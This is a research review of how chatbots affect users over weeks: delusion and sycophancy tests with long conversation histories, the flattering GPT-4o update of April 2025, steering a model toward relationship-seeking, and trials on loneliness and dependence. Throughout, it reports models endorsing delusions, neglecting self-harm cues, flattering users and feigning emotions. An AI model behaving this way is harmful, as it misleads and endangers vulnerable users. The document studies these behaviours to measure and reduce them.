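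Two studies of delusions varied how much earlier conversation the models saw. Nicholls and colleagues started from a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher, playing a depressed and withdrawn man called Lee, talked with GPT-5 Instant until both were treating reality as a computer simulation. They then sent five models a set of worrying messages, such as a plan to stop psychiatric medication, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns, or all 116. People who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour and for protective behaviour.

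GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 and then 2.12 as the history grew. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 even with no history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective as the conversation grew. A test without history would have underestimated both the danger of GPT-4o and the safety of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant. But Lee's delusion also deepened over the 116 turns, so the models were reacting to a sicker user as well as a longer text.

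*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replaced the role play with chats from 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The testers split these chats into 589 histories of up to 20 messages. The model under test replied to each user message, and a judge model checked the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic attachment. The testers then discarded the reply and continued with the original transcript.

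GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of replies, compared with 86.2% for the original chatbots, most of which were GPT-4o. But the researchers had picked out the harmful passages, and when they reran GPT-4o on the same messages, its rate was 50.3%. Rerunning GPT-4o therefore reproduced about half of GPT-5.4's apparent improvement.

Moore and colleagues also restored earlier parts of the conversations. With 350 more messages in view, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship-building behaviour by about 6, even after adjusting for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Sycophancy did not change detectably. These results come close to a dose-response curve for the model's behaviour, with the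 length of the history as the dose.

### Conversations with simulated users

In all these tests, the user's next message is the same whatever the model replies. A simulated user can react, so a bad reply can lead to a worse question. Simulation is also safe, because no vulnerable person has to talk to a chatbot that may encourage a delusion. It is cheap and fast, and testers can run the same persona against many models.

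Spiral-Bench, which Sam Paech released in 2025, is an early example. The benchmark instructs the model Kimi K2 to play a curious, overeager "seeker" who eventually starts ranting about delusional beliefs, according to Tim Hua's investigation *AI induced psychosis*. Moore and colleagues report that a judge model scores the tested model's replies on nine kinds of behaviour, and that every model Paech tested reinforced delusions.

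*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, adapted the test for 56 conversations of 20 turns, some through the API and some in ChatGPT. Klem and Peters give the results for open flattery, which the judge rated for intensity up to 3. GPT-4o averaged 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 averaged 0.77 and 0.78. GPT-4o therefore scored higher through the API, the reverse of the general pattern that Klem and Peters found in single replies. However, Kirgis and colleagues measured open praise rather than softened criticism, and they reported no significance test for the difference.

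Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, produced 4,200 conversations of 16 turns each, in matched pairs. They wrote 30 personas based on 40 real cases and had a language model play two versions of each. Distress built up in the same way in both versions, but only one held a delusional belief, so any difference in the chatbot's behaviour should come from the delusion.

With the delusional personas, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53–61% for three smaller open models. In the matched conversations, no model exceeded 6%. One of the small models, OLMo-3-7B, directed users to help in 37.2% of turns when they talked of harming themselves or others, but in only 8.3% when the same talk was part of a delusion. When asked to assess the distress, all the models recognised it almost as often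 with the delusion as without, so OLMo-3-7B's lower rate was not due to overlooking it.

Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each premise a model leaves unchallenged makes it harder for the model to intervene later. In the delusional conversations, longer runs of accepted premises went with fewer interventions (a correlation of −0.44). This is consistent with the effect building up within a conversation, but it could also be that the weaker models tend both to accept premises and to fail to intervene. How fast the distress escalated made no detectable difference to the average results.

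In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the simulated user more lifelike. Using 516 published psychotherapy cases, they trained one model to map how a patient's thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect each other. For example, anxiety may lead a patient to avoid talking about a problem, which increases isolation and then anxiety. A second model speaks as the patient the map describes. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated their authenticity at 4.60 out of 5, but found them less consistent than the best rival simulator's patients.

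The SimAI team ran 42 simulated users against three models and applied the scoring scheme from Nicholls and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then GPT-4o. Nicholls and colleagues had also found Claude much safer than the other two, so on this point the low-cost simulation gave the same result as human role play.

### A release that passed its tests

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that passed the company's checks and reached ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

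Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of safety and of skills such as maths and coding. Experienced testers tried the model by hand, and a trial gave it to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The automated results looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy that could have backed up their impression. OpenAI released the model anyway, a decision it later called wrong. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

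OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and block a launch over worrying behaviour even if the numbers looked good.

OpenAI had not measured flattery at all. It may not have needed a longer test to catch the change, since users noticed it within days and a test of single replies, such as ELEPHANT, might well have detected it. A more gradual change might not have provoked the complaints that made OpenAI act.

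Developers have since begun to publish results on emotional reliance and longer conversations in system cards (documents that describe a model's tests) and related reports. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations that suggested such reliance, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version.

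Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) covers conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single high-risk messages, in 86% of longer test conversations, and 70% of the time when it continued real conversations that older Claude models had begun. These sets differ in difficulty as well as length, so the decline does not isolate the effect of conversation history. Still, the single-message score is a poor guide to how the model handles the harder cases.

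### What the scores leave out

All these scores describe text that a model produced. If a model confirms a delusion in 5% of its replies, that figure is not enough to work out how many users will come to believe something false. Some users will argue with the chatbot or close the window, and a few may find a single reply convincing. Moore and colleagues warn that even a strong result on their test does not show that a model is clinically safe.

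Simulated users do not show how real people would respond to a chatbot over long use. *Lost in Delusion* scripted when the simulated user would become more distressed, so its decline followed a schedule whatever the chatbot wrote. SimAI's users have more freedom, but the team acknowledges that a simulated patient who seems realistic to clinicians may not work internally like a real one. If a simulated user ends up trusting only the chatbot, testers learn how one language model continues a story when another encourages it, but not how often a lonely person would do the same. Mitchell and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the model as an intervention and use psychological scales to measure its effects on people.

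The tests also leave out most of the time between sessions. Jain and colleagues joined two weeks of chats into one continuous text, and the 116 turns with Lee reached each model as a single block. That may be a fair picture of what a model processes, but it omits the sleep, forgetting and second thoughts that a person has between sessions. A simulated user that can see the whole transcript forgets nothing. Sterna and colleagues left a day between messages, but their user was a scripted character who experienced nothing during that day.

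People also change what they want from a chatbot. Nicholls and colleagues note that reported cases of delusion often began with practical requests and moved on to personal or philosophical subjects. Tests usually set the user's goal in advance, such as getting advice about a quarrel, so they cannot show whether using an assistant for homework makes a teenager more likely to turn to it for comfort later, or whether someone who wants frank criticism now will want only reassurance a few months later.

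Finally, the test scores don't reflect whether a user has other people to ask. A flattering reply about a quarrel may matter far more to someone who has stopped talking to friends than to someone who also discusses the quarrel with them, even if the two transcripts are identical.

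## What have trials found when people talk to an AI for weeks?

In trials lasting two to five weeks, people who talked to a chatbot mostly ended up no lonelier and no happier than people in the comparison groups. Chatbot use changed how people felt about the chatbot, how ready they were to ask it for advice and, in one trial, how satisfied they were with their social lives. Most of these effects appeared early and then held steady or faded, but a few grew slightly.

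### How to test for growth

To test whether a gap between groups widened during a trial, researchers fit a model of this kind to the repeated measurements:

score = β₀ + β₁ × condition + β₂ × week + β₃ × (condition × week)

Condition is 1 for people with the exposure and 0 for the others, and the weeks count from 0. β₁ is the gap between the groups in the first week, β₂ is the weekly change in the comparison group, and β₃ is the weekly change in the gap. Suppose flattery lowers people's satisfaction with their friends by 0.2 points after one session and then has no further effect. Then β₁ is −0.2 and β₃ is zero. If flattery lowers satisfaction by another 0.1 points every week, β₃ is −0.1. If everyone's satisfaction falls equally as winter sets in, only β₂ changes. Evidence that the exposure causes a build-up has to come from β₃, which statisticians call the interaction of condition and time.

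*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the user based on a questionnaire, and the third group's had no information about the user. Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session (*d* = 0.19 per session) and rated it as more competent and more useful. But closeness rose at about the same rate in all three groups, so there was no sign that personalisation caused the increase. Repeated contact may have caused it, or people may have become used to the task and the questions. The trial cannot separate these explanations because every participant had a chatbot.

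The number of personal details that participants revealed in their messages rose by about 0.16 per session in the group without personalisation, and by about 0.10 more than that with the chatbot that had memory. Participants' own ratings of how much they had disclosed showed no such difference. A slowly building harm would produce this kind of steady rise, but Akbulut and colleagues treat the count as exploratory and did not correct it for the number of tests they ran.

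Growth in the gap between two groups is harder to detect than the gap itself. Suppose the gap widens from 0.15 standard deviations in the first week to 0.25 in the last, and participants' first-week and last-week scores have a correlation of 0.5. The average gap is 0.2 and the growth is 0.1, so a trial would need about five times as many participants to detect the growth as reliably as the average gap. If a trial of a few hundred people finds no significant interaction between group and time, the effect may still be growing slowly.

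### Loneliness

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health (a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with social life) in any of four surveys. People in the chatbot group also did not report a greater effect on their relationships than people in the word-game group.

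Only 155 people finished, about 78 in each group. A trial of that size has roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so the null results are better evidence against large effects than small ones.

The chatbot group did score higher than the word-game group on one measure, wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now". On a five-point scale, the groups averaged 1.95 and 1.46 on day 7, and 1.94 and 1.49 on day 14. The difference showed no sign of building up after the first week, and by day 21 it was no longer significant. The chatbot may have prompted a wish for human company or failed to satisfy one, and the scale cannot distinguish between these.

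Participants' own impressions were more favourable than the scales. Those who attributed more human qualities to Replika also reported more positive effects on their relationships, but their social health scores showed no corresponding pattern. People chose how human to consider the chatbot, so this correlation does not show that seeing it as human changed anything. (Some participants attributed minds to the word games too.)

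One trial compared a chatbot with the human company it might replace. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal. Loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted a person, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

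*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* notes that earlier studies found immediate benefits from brief conversations with chatbots. Those findings and this trial's can both be true if the benefits wear off between conversations. The students who used the chatbot did not become lonelier than those who kept a journal, so any harm would come from choosing the chatbot over a person who was available.

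A larger trial assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. They found no significant effect of the assigned voice or topic on any of the four, although the conversations differed. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

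The first version of the paper's abstract, from March 2025, said that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank at high levels of use. It also reported small effects of conversation topic. The revised abstract says that the researchers detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that voice protects people from loneliness, or that personal conversations make them lonelier, is relying on claims that the revision dropped.

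Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the association between heavier use and worse outcomes does not come from random assignment. People who were becoming lonelier may have talked to the chatbot more. Every group used a chatbot, so the null result applies only to differences between versions. If all the versions had made people lonelier by the same amount, the trial would still have found no difference between them.

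### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the main trial of flattery over several weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults, recruited to match the census, to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do real harm.

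All three chatbots used GPT-4o, which tends to flatter without being told to, so the neutral version had a second step that removed validating language from each reply. The one-session experiments by Cheng and colleagues lacked such a neutral comparison.

On a seven-point scale, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group (*d* = 0.20). They did not spend less time with others. The satisfaction measure was exploratory but registered in advance, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

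These two groups did not differ significantly on several other measures. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt about as well understood by other humans as people who used the neutral one. They were no less willing to admit they might be wrong, and did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that satisfaction fell because the sycophantic chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did, so human company seemed less special. In their analysis, the narrower gap in feeling understood accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. But they did not assign this gap at random, so the explanation is less certain than the effect itself. They also tested whether flattered users came to think worse of the people they had been discussing, and found no increase in blame after one conversation in a separate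 study of 1,099 people.

The sycophantic chatbot also weakened people's preference for friends and family over AI for personal advice. They still leaned towards humans, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group (*d* = 0.19). This shift appeared early and lasted through all three weeks, but did not clearly build up.

The 0.19-point difference in satisfaction is also a gap between groups across the trial, so it does not show that satisfaction fell further each week. The group with no chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, so comparisons with that group cannot show when an effect began. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people expect to need more effort to get a friend or relative to understand them (*d* = 0.18). The outcome is different, but finding an effect of similar size after one session gives some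 reason to think that much of the effect of flattery is immediate.

Over the three weeks, participants in both the sycophantic and neutral groups felt slightly more understood by the chatbot, with a steeper increase in the sycophantic group. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so better knowledge of the user cannot explain the increase. No other measure taken after each session increased. Helpfulness was consistently higher in the sycophantic group, while mood after the conversations and certainty stayed flat or declined slightly.

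A greater readiness to ask for advice would matter more if people acted on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, in which participants discussed health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of these, 75% later reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the follow-up was two weeks later and that the share was 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. Although the trial lasted for weeks, participants had only one conversation with the AI, so it can show that one piece of advice affects later behaviour, but not whether repeated advice makes people more likely to comply.

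### Turning friendliness up and down

The most detailed evidence on dose and time comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses simulated emotions, claims to have had its own experiences, confides in the user and shows an interest in the friendship.

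Researchers could simply instruct a model to be friendlier, but users can undo this by asking it to change its style. Kirk and colleagues instead intervened in the model's internal processing. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers. The researchers collected pairs of replies to the same messages, one relationship-seeking and one distant. From almost 16,000 training examples they derived a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes the first kind of reply more likely when added to the activations at one layer. Subtracting it makes the distant kind more likely. A multiplier, λ (lambda), sets the dose:

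new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The trial used Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Setting λ to 1 adds the full vector, and setting it to −1 subtracts it.

In a preliminary study, 297 people judged the chatbot more relationship-seeking as the steering setting λ rose, with little loss of coherence. When simulated users asked a strongly steered model to change its manner, its relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models that had only written instructions dropped by about 4 points.

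The vector changed sycophancy as well as friendliness. Scores on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. Some of the effects that follow may therefore come from sycophancy rather than friendliness, and the trial cannot separate the two.

In the main trial, 1,996 British adults began four weeks of conversations with a chatbot, each lasting 5 to 10 minutes, every weekday. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings, to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. For comparison, 1,506 other people in a second trial had one session instead of about 20 and answered a further survey about a month later.

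### More friendliness is not always more effective

Engagement, attachment, the tendency to see the chatbot as a friend and the wish for future AI companionship all rose with relationship-seeking to a peak at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that very strong displays of emotion or claims of lived experience put people off.

The trial tested only five settings, so the peak's location is only approximate. The strongest response could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the smooth curve between the tested points depends on the equation the researchers fitted. Still, because the response dropped at the highest setting, comparing only the friendliest and coldest chatbots would have understated the effect a moderately friendly one can have.

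Ordinary chatbots fall near this middle range. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking increased over that period. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28.

### Liking the chatbot less and missing it more

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was on a 100-point scale. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding versions (λ below 0). By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people gradually tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the relationship-avoiding ones. This clear change over time goes against the idea that a pleasing chatbot becomes steadily more pleasing.

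Attachment followed a different pattern. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations had ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Separation distress averaged about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It also rose in every group, by 1.92 points a week, and each additional unit of λ added 0.61 points to the weekly rise. The gap between λ = −1 and λ = 1 therefore widened by about 1.2 points a week, or 3.7 points from the first week to the fourth.

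This is the trial's best-known evidence of build-up, but it is fragile. The *p*-value for the widening gap was 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The final week drove the rise, and by then participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, so the question was no longer about a break until Monday, as it had been in earlier weeks. Some of the sadness might also have come from losing a routine or a paid task. The result could reflect attachment that grew all month, or existing attachment that people noticed only when they had to leave. More weekly measurements before anyone mentioned an ending would help to distinguish these explanations.

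Over the month, people felt less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it, and these feelings declined faster with the relationship-seeking versions. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattered users felt more understood as the weeks passed. The trials used different chatbots, topics and questions, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. The conflict is a reason not to treat either trend as a general rule.

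The evidence that effects grew over time was stronger for conversation topic than for friendliness. In the first week, people assigned to emotional topics scored 7.2 points higher than those who debated policy on a measure of reliance, which combined wanting to consult the chatbot between sessions with acting on what it had said. By the fourth week, the difference was 10.1 points. The difference in how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts grew from 4.2 to 9.3 points. Both increases were well beyond what chance would usually produce. However, people may simply get better at confiding in a chatbot with practice, and a debate about housing policy gives them less personal advice to act on.

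Other effects had settled by the first weekly survey. Relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot made people see it as more of a friend and less of a tool, by about 14 points, and this difference did not change significantly afterwards.

### No lasting benefit to well-being

Immediately after a conversation, relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood slightly more than the cold versions did, but this advantage shrank over the month. After four weeks, the two kinds had the same estimated effect on emotional health, a combined score based mainly on depression, anxiety and general well-being (difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The estimated difference in social health, which covers loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10).

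These null results are more informative than those from the Replika trial because the intervals are narrow enough to rule out even a small average effect of 0.2 in either direction. They don't rule out an effect of using chatbots in general, since the cold versions were chatbots too.

People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had a single session, those who discussed policy improved, while those who discussed emotions stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit they could have had from something else, without harming them directly.

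That interpretation depends on comparing the two trials, and people were not randomly assigned to have one session or about 20. Both samples came from the same pool, which makes them similar, but people who sign up for a month may still differ from people who sign up for less.

After a month of conversations, relationship-seeking versions had raised people's stated intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points compared with cold versions, while a single session had no significant effect. But people who had many sessions answered on the day of their last one, and people who had only one answered about a month after it. The difference could therefore reflect the amount of exposure, the time since it ended, or both. A fairer test would randomly assign people to one session or 20 and ask everyone at the same interval after their last session.

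A behavioural measure avoids the problem of timing because people in both trials made the choice it records at the end of a session. At the end of the trial, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. In the month-long trial 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. However, participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

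### One more person in every 23

To look for problems that the averages might hide, Kirk and colleagues estimated how each participant's liking for the chatbot and separation distress changed over time. For 23.0% of participants, liking fell while distress rose, a pattern they called "decoupled dependency".

To compare groups, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology of how many people must have an exposure for one additional person to be affected:

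number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

If 10% of exposed people and 5% of others develop a rash, there is one extra case for every 20 people exposed, so the number needed to harm is 20. The number was 23 for relationship-seeking chatbots compared with relationship-avoiding ones, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with relationship-seeking chatbots had the pattern, compared with 21% of people with relationship-avoiding ones. The number was 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with relationship-seeking chatbots were compared with people who debated policy with relationship-avoiding ones.

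The figure does not mean that one in 23 chatbot users becomes dependent. The comparison was with a colder chatbot, and about a fifth of the people who used that one showed the same pattern of falling liking and rising distress. A quarter of people would show it if liking and distress each drifted up or down at random. The classification depended only on the direction of each slope, so a tiny change counted as much as a large one. It also did not require that people found the chatbot hard to give up or that using it harmed them, both of which are part of dependence.

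The statistical evidence is borderline too. Kirk and colleagues tested only for an increase in risk and got *p* = 0.025, which would be about 0.05 if they had tested for a change in either direction. The data are therefore compatible with a difference close to zero or with one nearly twice as large as the estimate. The evidence for the combined exposure was stronger (*p* = 0.002).

### Attachment to everyday chatbots

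In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to use a commercial chatbot (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi) for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. Another 60 people used AI and the internet as usual. The researchers balanced the groups for gender, mental health conditions and earlier AI use.

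Attachment to the chatbot rose by 61% in the active group and 28% in the usual-use group, a difference of 33 percentage points. The margin of error was wide, from 2 to 64 points, and attachment was one of 20 measures on which the researchers compared the groups. On average, participants still disagreed that they felt attached, but some felt strongly attached. One wrote of ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

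Dependence did not increase more in the active group (a difference of −0.7 points, with an uncertainty interval from −11.7 to 10.3). The active group agreed slightly more that AI had made their mental health problems worse, but both groups' average answers were close to "strongly disagree".

Chandra and colleagues also tested whether the differences between the groups kept growing from week to week and found no significant interaction with time on any measure. The active group had become more attached since the start, but the study doesn't show that its attachment kept growing faster than the other group's. With 149 people, the study could easily have missed slow growth.

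The results with a measured time course look like this when set side by side:

| Trial | Difference between groups | How the difference changed |
|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | More desire for company with Replika than with word games | Present on days 7 and 14, not significant on day 21 |
| Chandra and colleagues | More attachment with active social use | No detectable widening from week to week |
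| Ibrahim and colleagues | Greater readiness to ask a sycophantic chatbot for advice | Early and lasting |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Feeling more understood by a sycophantic chatbot | Present from the start, then grew slightly |
| Kirk and colleagues | More engagement with a warm chatbot | Shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Kirk and colleagues | More separation distress with a warm chatbot | Grew slightly, mainly in the final week |
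| Kirk and colleagues | More reliance and confiding with emotional topics | Grew over four weeks |

The only differences between groups that grew during these trials were in the user's relationship with the chatbot. None of the trials found that loneliness, depression or time spent with other people got steadily worse in one group relative to another. Such harms may be absent, may take longer than five weeks to appear, or may require more exposure than the trials gave people.

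### Dropout, pay and fixed schedules

When people drop out of a trial, the average score can change even if no one's own score does. Suppose five participants rate their attachment at 20 and five at 60, for an average of 40. If two of the less attached people leave, the average rises to 45 although no one has become more attached. Analyses that track each person's scores over time reduce this problem, but they cannot show how the people who left would have changed.

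Chandra and colleagues lost 25% of their participants. They paid people for each part, even if those people didn't finish the whole study, to avoid penalising anyone who left. Guingrich and Graziano lost 15%, and Ibrahim and colleagues lost 15.7% in the chatbot groups and 10% in the group without a chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, 91% of those who began the conversations reached the end.

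Separate studies by Kirk, Ibrahim and Akbulut and their colleagues found no significant difference in dropout rates between conditions. That is reassuring, but people may still have left different conditions for different reasons. For example, a flattering chatbot might bore sceptical people, while a challenging one might upset sensitive people. Ibrahim and colleagues kept participants with missing answers in their analysis, assuming that the recorded data explained why those answers were missing. Akbulut and colleagues, and Guingrich and Graziano, analysed only people who finished.

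Payment kept people in these trials and also determined how much they used the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano paid a weekly bonus of $5 for five days of use, $7 for six and $10 for all seven, and warned people that using it on fewer than four days might end their participation. Participants averaged 6.6 days a week in both groups. This makes the dose reliable, but it removes the behaviour that would reveal a growing need. Someone who wants to talk for three hours and someone who is only there for the bonus can both appear in the data as ten minutes a day. (The trial in which people gave up AI assistants asks a different question, about what happens when use stops.)

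The schedules also involved little time talking to the AI. The main daily conversations in Kirk and colleagues' trial added up to 100 to 200 minutes over the month. A person who talks to a chatbot for an hour a day passes that total within four days. The minimum in the Replika trial was three and a half hours over three weeks.

Privacy precautions may have weakened the exposure further, because people may form stronger attachments when they confide more freely. Guingrich and Graziano asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying. Chandra and colleagues repeatedly reminded participants that researchers could read their conversations.

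Finally, trials of this size provide little evidence about rare, severe harm. Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people at each setting of λ in the month-long trial. If none of 400 people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 130. The researchers also monitored participants' welfare and gave them a button to stop a conversation and alert the team, safeguards that someone in a worsening conversation may not have outside a trial. Participants used the button only for technical problems.

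## How can dependence be told from frequent use?

Frequent use counts as dependence only if the person finds the AI system hard to give up and is worse off for needing it. Hours of use don't measure either of these. A programmer may keep a chatbot open all day because the job requires it, while someone who writes to one for ten minutes every night may be unable to sleep without it.

Researchers have used "dependence" to mean heavy use, emotional reliance, loss of skill, loss of control over use, or distress on stopping. A person can have any of these without the others. A student who has a chatbot write every essay may lose the ability to write one but not miss the chatbot during the holidays. Someone else may grieve for a discontinued companion app without having lost any skill.

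### What the questionnaires ask

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies of problematic AI use. Almost all were surveys, and more than half recruited university students. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 that used items from several existing scales. The table gives items from the two papers, each with a harmless reason someone might agree with it.

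| Meaning of dependence | Sample item | Innocent reason to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" | It gives useful answers |
| Emotional reliance | "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" | The person likes it but could do without it |
| Loss of control | "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" | The person's work requires it |
| Distress on stopping | "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | The person has a deadline |

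Loss of skill is not in the table because researchers have to test people to measure it. A questionnaire can record only whether they feel out of practice.

The three items about ChatGPT come from one study, which combined them into a single score. Two people could get the same total, one because they can't stop using ChatGPT and the other because they find it friendly and convenient. Dagnino and colleagues also compared what each study claimed to measure with what its questions covered. Of the seven studies they could compare on cognitive overreliance (letting AI replace one's own thinking), only two had questions that mainly measured it. Of the six they could compare on emotional dependence, only one did, and four of the others measured addiction-like behaviour.

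Five of the 37 studies set out to validate a new scale. Validation often relies on factor analysis, which checks whether answers to related questions rise and fall together. Passing that check doesn't show that high scorers have a problem. To show that, researchers would have to compare the scores with something outside the questionnaire, such as a clinical interview or a failed attempt to cut down. There is no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction to compare them with.

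Many scales take their questions from research on gambling, gaming or social media, and one study took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Dagnino and colleagues object that this assumes AI use has the structure of an addiction, when the studies should test whether it does. Another scale, which five later studies adopted, covers fear of becoming obsolete and the need to appear up to date. A person who worries about losing their job to AI could score highly on these items without using AI much.

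Milton and colleagues also found that the 74 participants who agreed that they felt dependent on chatbots disagreed, on average, with the items on existing dependence scales. Their median answer to the item about feeling uneasy without a chatbot was 2 out of 4, compared with 1 for everyone else. Both groups gave the lowest possible answer to the item about whether they could bear to lose access.

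The scales may not measure what young adults mean by dependence, or young adults may use the word loosely. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Feeling dependent correlated more strongly with how often people used chatbots (0.53) than with answers to any other question in the survey. Those who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, and the rest several times a week. Session length made no clear difference.

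### Why taking the AI away is a stronger test

Someone who agrees that they would feel uncomfortable without ChatGPT is making a prediction they may never have tested. Researchers can instead take the AI away from a random half of users and observe what happens.

The relevant evidence depends on the kind of dependence. Craving AI and breaking promises to stay away from it would suggest loss of control, while doing a task worse than before ever using AI would suggest loss of skill. Being slower or more irritable without AI is weaker evidence, because losing any useful tool, such as a rural commuter's car, has that effect.

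### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues ran a trial of this kind with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. All of them had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give them up for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. Asking the second group to stop briefly made it harder for participants to guess which result the researchers expected.

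A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Participants answered surveys before, during and at the end of the two weeks, and short daily questions about whom they had seen and how they had spent their time. The table shows how the two-week group's change differed from the one-day group's, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
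|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
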